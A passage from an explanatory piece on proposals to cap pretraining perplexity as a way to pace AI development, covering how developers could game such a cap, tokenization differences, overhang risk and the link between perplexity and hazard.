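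Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining loss to push developers towards reinforcement learning. He calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures in reply to Pachocki, but he objects that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and be easy to game. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so a limit on perplexity could lead developers to rely more on a riskier method.

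*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a developer could game a perplexity limit. A very capable model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version. Suppose a developer trained a model to give 1% of tokens a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten. The model's perplexity would rise by 12%, but its ability on most tasks might hardly change.

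Honestly reported figures can also mislead, because developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, a perplexity of 20 for the first is equivalent to 11 for the second. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

They are more concerned about unused progress building up. If developers kept finding better training methods during a two-year limit, the sixfold rate would let them get 36 times as much from the same computers when it ended. They would still support a limit on perplexity, preferably combined with restrictions on research into better training methods, because even a temporary delay provides extra time.

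But slowing progress is a different aim from keeping a risk below a stated frequency. Like a capability level, perplexity does not depend on how many copies of a model are running or for how long. To turn a perplexity limit into a tolerable frequency, a regulator would need to know how hazardous models are at each perplexity. When OpenAI published its figures, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.
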